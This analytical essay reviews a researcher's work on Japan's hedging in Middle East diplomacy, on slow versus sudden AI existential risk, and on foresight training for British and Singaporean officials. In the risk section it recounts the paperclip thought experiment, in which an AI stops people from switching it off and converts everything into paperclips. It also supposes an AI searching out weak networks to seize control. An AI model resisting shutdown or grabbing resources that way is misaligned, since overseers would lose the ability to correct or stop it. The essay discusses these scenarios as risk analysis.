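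Heng's best evidence comes from 2019 and 2020. In June 2019 Abe Shinzo became the first Japanese prime minister to visit Tehran in 41 years, hoping to calm the dispute between Iran and the Trump administration. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, told him in front of television cameras that he was wasting his time. During the visit, unknown attackers hit a Japanese-operated tanker. The United States then organised a naval coalition, Operation Sentinel, and Trump complained that countries like Japan should protect their own ships. Japan agreed to cooperate with the coalition but did not join it. It sent destroyers on a separate mission to collect information, and kept them out of the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz to avoid antagonising Iran. Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, reacted favourably.

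Japan would have joined the coalition if it had only been bandwagoning, but it also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2019 under American pressure. It seems to keep its distance from American policy where the consequences are fairly minor, in its diplomatic language and the route of its patrols, and to give way where American sanctions could do real damage. *Between Scylla and Charybdis*, an article on Japan's response to the Hamas attack of October 2023, argues that alignment with American policy in the region became increasingly central from the early 1990s. Heng's account needs to allow for that trend, because hedging offers Japan limited protection if it gives way under pressure.

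Domestic politics can also produce behaviour that looks like hedging. The United Arab Emirates wanted to buy Japan's C-2 military transport aircraft, but the deal stalled after protesters in Japan opposed it, fearing that the Emirates would use the aircraft in Yemen. Heng sees Japan's general caution about military cooperation with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia as another sign of hedging, since both countries were fighting Iran's allies. But the protests alone may explain why the aircraft deal stalled.

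Heng does not claim that hedging has made Japan influential. Kono called Japan an "honest broker" with no colonial past in the region, but Iran's leaders decided that Abe was working for Trump. When Saudi Arabia and others blockaded Qatar in 2017, Japan did little beyond supporting Kuwait's mediation, partly because Qatari gas kept arriving. China mediated when Saudi Arabia and Iran restored relations in March 2023, and the Middle East Institute reports that some critics in Tokyo thought Japan should have done it.

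Japan's response to the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026 was consistent with Heng's account, in which Japan keeps a careful distance and lacks influence. Soh (2026), in *Japan's Balancing Act in the Iran War*, describes how Takaichi Sanae's government neither endorsed nor condemned the strikes and kept talking to Iran, while Trump called on Japan and others to send warships to Hormuz. Japan sent none. According to ISDP's *Beyond Hormuz*, Takaichi contacted the White House on 8 April after a 25-minute call with Tehran, hoping to start a dialogue, but quickly played down any formal role as mediator.

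Takaichi told Trump that Japanese law restricted what the navy could do. Under legislation from 2015, Japan may use limited force to help a friendly country only if an attack on that country threatens Japan's own survival. This explanation implies that Japan stayed out because of legal limits rather than hedging. But the government decides when the test is met, and Takaichi had already told parliament that the war did not meet it. Soh calls that position a "political pretext" for supporting the United States diplomatically without sending forces.

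## AI as a slow danger, and how governments might prepare for it

In 2023, Heng gave a talk called "AI and Security as a Boring Apocalypse?" at a joint event of the universities of Cambridge and Tokyo. According to the University of Tokyo's summary, *AI Trends, Opportunities and Threats*, Heng discussed how the media portray AI as an existential risk and how valid this commentary is. Heng suggested that it may be better to avoid overly alarmist claims and do more "routine" work, repairing systemic weaknesses and building social and political structures that can cope with AI. Someone could accept this advice and still think that AI might cause a catastrophe.

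Heng may have changed his mind since. In the journal article *Building futures literacy* (Heng, 2024), he distinguished dangers that unfold in minutes, such as nuclear war, from slow-burning ones, but did not say which kind AI was. He later coordinated another Tokyo–Cambridge session, on AI, social relations and the integrity of information, which the University of Tokyo advertised as covering both disinformation and the AI tools that detect it. Heng had also mentioned disinformation in the 2023 talk, but the advertisement is poor evidence of his own opinion because the session had several speakers.

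### The boring apocalypse

The phrase "boring apocalypse" comes from *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018). Heng knew Matthijs Maas, who spoke at *Resilience and Global Risks*, a 2021 University of Tokyo online seminar that Heng moderated.

Liu and colleagues thought that research on existential risk concentrated too much on single, spectacular events. They borrowed a formula from disaster studies:

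Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside source of danger, vulnerability is a weakness in society that lets the hazard do harm, and exposure is the contact between them. If the hazard is an earthquake, a town with badly built houses is vulnerable to it, and the town is exposed if it stands in an earthquake zone. Nobody can stop the earthquake, but the town can enforce a building code. Because the formula multiplies the three terms, halving the vulnerability reduces the risk as much as halving the hazard would. Nobody has units for the terms, so the formula helps people think about a danger but cannot measure it.

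Some vulnerabilities are part of being human, such as the need for food and air. Others result from omission, such as the lack of a defence against asteroids, or from negligence, such as security flaws in computer chips used worldwide. Governments maintain some on purpose. For example, an intelligence agency may keep quiet about a software flaw that it hopes to use against a rival. Laws can help reduce chip flaws and limit this kind of secrecy, though they cannot remove basic human needs.

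Liu and colleagues gave several examples of how AI could be dangerous, none of which requires a machine smarter than people. AI surveillance might catch someone who is engineering a pandemic, but it might also help a totalitarian government find its opponents, or reveal where a country hides the nuclear weapons that deter its enemies. Unemployment, automated cyberattacks and propaganda might make the public so distrustful that governments regulate in a hurry or stop cooperating on other dangers.

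They still considered it crucial to deal with the danger from a superintelligent AI. They also accepted that a few hazards, such as a physics experiment that made Earth's surroundings uninhabitable, are so large that resilience would hardly help. Governments would have to prevent these directly. Much of the disagreement about Heng's advice is over whether advanced AI is a hazard this large.

### The case for sudden harm

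Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the more familiar view that a superintelligent AI could cause an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The argument begins with the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable AI need not share any human goals. Almost any goal is also easier to achieve with more resources and without interruption. In a well-known example by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has a reason to stop people from switching it off and to turn everything it can reach, including their bodies, into paperclips.

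If this is right, Heng's routine work would help much less. Good hospitals and trusted courts help a society recover from a disaster only if people survive it. The earthquake comparison also becomes misleading because, unlike an earthquake, a capable AI working against people could search for the weakest computer network. Resilience would still have some value, since secure networks would make it harder for such an AI to gain control of anything important.

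Kasirzadeh defends an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, which is close to the boring apocalypse. Under this hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and fabricated material has made rational public debate nearly impossible. The scenario illustrates how a collapse could happen but doesn't establish how likely it is, and Kasirzadeh leaves open where the point of no return would lie. Societies have often survived mass unemployment and propaganda, so the claim that gradual harm could lead to extinction needs as much support as the claim that a sudden catastrophe could.

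A government can prepare for both decisive and accumulative AI risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey, covers both kinds and lists mass unemployment and the concentration of power among the accumulative ones.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) is more dismissive of sudden catastrophe than Heng was. It argues that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, had not appeared after 60 years, and that governments should deal with present harms such as job losses and bias. The argument rests on the record up to 2025, so it loses its force if AI speeds up AI research. Faster research would fall well short of a sudden takeover, but it would also be a problem for Heng's approach, because it would leave less time to repair institutions, which takes years.

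A backlog of software flaws would fit the boring apocalypse better. If AI found flaws faster than people could fix them, there would be too few people and too little time to make the repairs, which is the kind of dull problem Heng wanted governments to work on. But a large stock of known, unrepaired flaws would also help any person or AI that wanted to do a great deal of damage at once.

### Teaching officials to imagine futures

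A government is more likely to repair a slowly growing weakness if its officials notice it before it becomes urgent. Heng studied how Britain and Singapore train officials to do this. For the 2024 article, he conducted 18 semi-structured interviews with civil servants in government futures units and with consultants. He had subjects in mind but let the interviewees turn to whatever they thought important, and he kept them anonymous so that they would speak more freely. He approached the first interviewees through academic and government contacts, and those interviewees referred him to others. He then compared what they said with speeches, policy statements and training documents.

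Both governments had become more interested in foresight after unpleasant surprises. Britain had fuel protests and an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in the early 2000s, and lost citizens in the attacks of September 2001. Singapore discovered an Islamist terrorist cell after those attacks and suffered the SARS epidemic in 2003. The two governments exchange staff, and Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures studied British methods before designing its own.

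Heng found that they try to make foresight easy, sociable and fun.

| Method | Britain | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Toolkits | The Government Office for Science's Futures Toolkit | Scenario Planning Plus, with workshops at the Civil Service College |
| Networks | Meetings of departments' most senior civil servants | Quarterly meetings of deputy secretaries, and a "Sandbox" for more junior staff |
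| Cards | A deck of 118 long-term trends | A deck of "driving forces", including the replacement of people by technology and AI |
| Fiction | Royal Air Force stories set in 2040 | "Faithflix", about spiritual connection through the internet |

The toolkits include horizon scanning (a search for early signs of change) and Delphi (in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others think). Some trainers have used role-playing exercises to familiarise policymakers with AI. In Britain, researchers developed a game called "Shutdown!" to help the Cabinet Office understand how the public would react to a national blackout.

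Senior supporters also matter. Peter Ho, a former head of Singapore's civil service, was instrumental in founding the Centre for Strategic Futures. Its staff then toured the ministries giving presentations, in what one of them called a "crazyesque roadshow". The same official thought "nagging" described the centre's work better than nudging.

Heng's main conclusion is that a common "linguistic architecture" is emerging. Futures staff in both countries used the same terms, such as "sense-making", and the same techniques. Heng thinks a shared vocabulary helps departments discuss dangers like AI that no single ministry handles, and can shape policy debates.

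The evidence for a shared vocabulary is good for futures staff but much weaker for the rest of the civil service. The specialists are closely connected. A consultant who advises Britain's environment ministry on futures wrote the British toolkit, and former government futures officials teach civil servants at universities in Singapore and Oxford. People with the same trainers will naturally use the same words. Because interviewees referred Heng to other interviewees, he was also more likely to meet people who already knew one another. A Japanese official told him that many civil servants do not share the specialists' way of thinking. Interviews with officials who had never worked in a futures unit would better test how far the vocabulary has spread.

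### From existential risk to uncertainty

Heng published this research in two versions that share much of the same evidence. In the March 2023 working paper, he asked how far governments could nudge policymakers to perceive existential risks in particular ways. The 2024 journal article is about how governments prepare civil servants for uncertainty and threats. In the article, he uses "threat" more loosely than in his work on war, to include vague dangers without an identifiable enemy.

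Heng changed small details to fit the new framing. In the working paper, Heng cites discussions with a British parliamentarian who observed that the ministerial code had nothing on "understanding what an XR [existential risk] might be". In the article, Heng writes that no such code explained what a "passive threat" might be.

The later framing suits the evidence better, because most of the training Heng describes is in general planning, and a deck of cards about population and technology shows little about how officials think of human extinction. But the change also makes the research less useful to anyone mainly worried about extreme dangers from AI, since an official who has learned to plan for an ageing population may not have learned to plan for an event that kills a tenth of humanity.

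Heng had practical reasons to be careful with the term "existential risk". Once, when he spoke to civil servants about AI and existential risk, one asked whether he meant something like the Terminator films. A consultant in London described policymakers' "allergic reaction" to the idea, and Heng agreed that it was something to avoid.

A futures officer in Singapore cautioned Heng that labels such as "existential risk" can make the necessary policies feel unattainable, which overwhelms policymakers and leads them to do less. For example, a health official who reads that hospital computers might fail for a week can order backup systems, but may have no idea how to respond to a warning that AI could end civilisation. A British official worried that attention to AI would distract from "pretty bad" risks such as the next pandemic.

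These are the opinions of a few experienced people, and Heng did not test them. One test would be to give two groups of officials the same briefing under different labels and compare what they proposed to do. Some evidence also suggests that strong language need not deter governments. Heng notes that Lee Hsien Loong, then Singapore's prime minister, called climate change an "existential risk", and Singapore's futures units kept working on it. Liu and colleagues list the public's habit of dismissing disasters as "Terminator headlines" among society's vulnerabilities. A milder label may make officials more likely to read a paper, but it may also lead them to prepare for too small a disaster.

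Heng did use the stronger terms among specialists. He was one of 11 co-authors of *Building a Science-Policy Interface for tackling the Global Governance* (Rios Rojas, Payne and colleagues, 2023), which discusses catastrophic and existential risks. The report came from a group that CSER set up in 2021 to bring researchers and policymakers closer together. People from more than 30 organisations took part. *Building a science-policy interface to tackle the global governance*, a notice from the United Nations disaster agency (UNDRR) inviting others to join, lists misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) among the group's concerns.

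One of Heng's interviewees had suggested a matchmaking service between academics and officials, because the two work to different timetables. The Cambridge group attempted something similar. CSER credits it with building trust and making views from poorer countries more prominent, and says members went on to work with UN offices. But CSER also calls the group "one tool among many". These achievements are mostly new relationships, which may or may not lead to better policy.

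### Does foresight change decisions?

Heng's use of the word "nudge" makes this question harder to answer. A nudge, in the sense that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made famous, changes how choices are presented without banning any or adding large incentives. A café that puts fruit at eye level is nudging its customers. Researchers can test this by comparing its sales with those of a café that hasn't moved its fruit.

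In the working paper, Heng suggested that futures staff might act as "choice architects" because they design the options that other officials consider. In the article he instead used a dictionary definition of a nudge as any gentle encouragement, which covers workshops, blogs and conversations with colleagues. He admitted that it would be "a very low threshold" to call almost everything that futures teams do a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense. He also said that the Government Office for Science had neither endorsed nor referred to Thaler and Sunstein's work. Nudging is therefore Heng's interpretation of the training, and the term explains little that "persuasion" would not.

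Researchers dispute whether ordinary nudges work. Heng cites a 2022 paper by Maximilian Maier and colleagues, "No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias". Publication bias arises when journals print successful experiments more readily than failures, which makes a method look better than it is. A two-day workshop is very different from a nudge such as setting out a bowl of fruit, so the paper does not show that foresight training fails, and supporters of the training cannot use the successes of ordinary nudges as evidence that it works.

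The interviews also cannot show whether foresight works, because most of Heng's interviewees ran, taught or sold it and so had an interest in its reputation. Some were still frank about its weaknesses. One consultant said futurists "tend not to be very good at linking futures work with outcomes". Others suggested modest signs of success, such as better questions or a more structured conversation, which officials could achieve without changing their decisions.

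The British government uses its national risk assessment to decide which dangers to prepare for. In October 2022 an official at the Government Office for Science told Heng that the assessment had not used the office's own Futures Toolkit. The assessment looked only two to five years ahead, which was too short for the toolkit's methods.

A boring apocalypse could develop without anyone making an obvious mistake. Suppose that over ten years most hospitals come to depend on AI from one company and let their older systems decay. Officials might notice the trend through horizon scanning in the second year, and could use a scenario exercise to explore what would happen if the company failed in the ninth. But if their risk assessment covered the next five years, they might correctly conclude each year that a serious failure was unlikely in that period. By the time the danger was close enough to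 rank highly, the hospitals would have few alternatives left.

The risk assessors also had a reasonable case, because they must rank dangers by likelihood and consequence so that departments know what to prepare for soon, and scenarios don't have probabilities attached. But the example suggests that a shared vocabulary is not enough. Britain had the toolkit, the networks and the specialists, and still did not use the toolkit in an exercise for which it might seem ideal.

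This is one official's account of one period, and long-term work did reach the national risk assessment by another route. The Ministry of Defence says the government used parts of the ministry's 2018 report on global trends to develop the assessment. Risk assessors may find it easier to use findings than a set of methods. To find out whether findings or methods improve decisions, researchers would have to compare assessments made with and without them, and check years later which dangers each assessment had missed.
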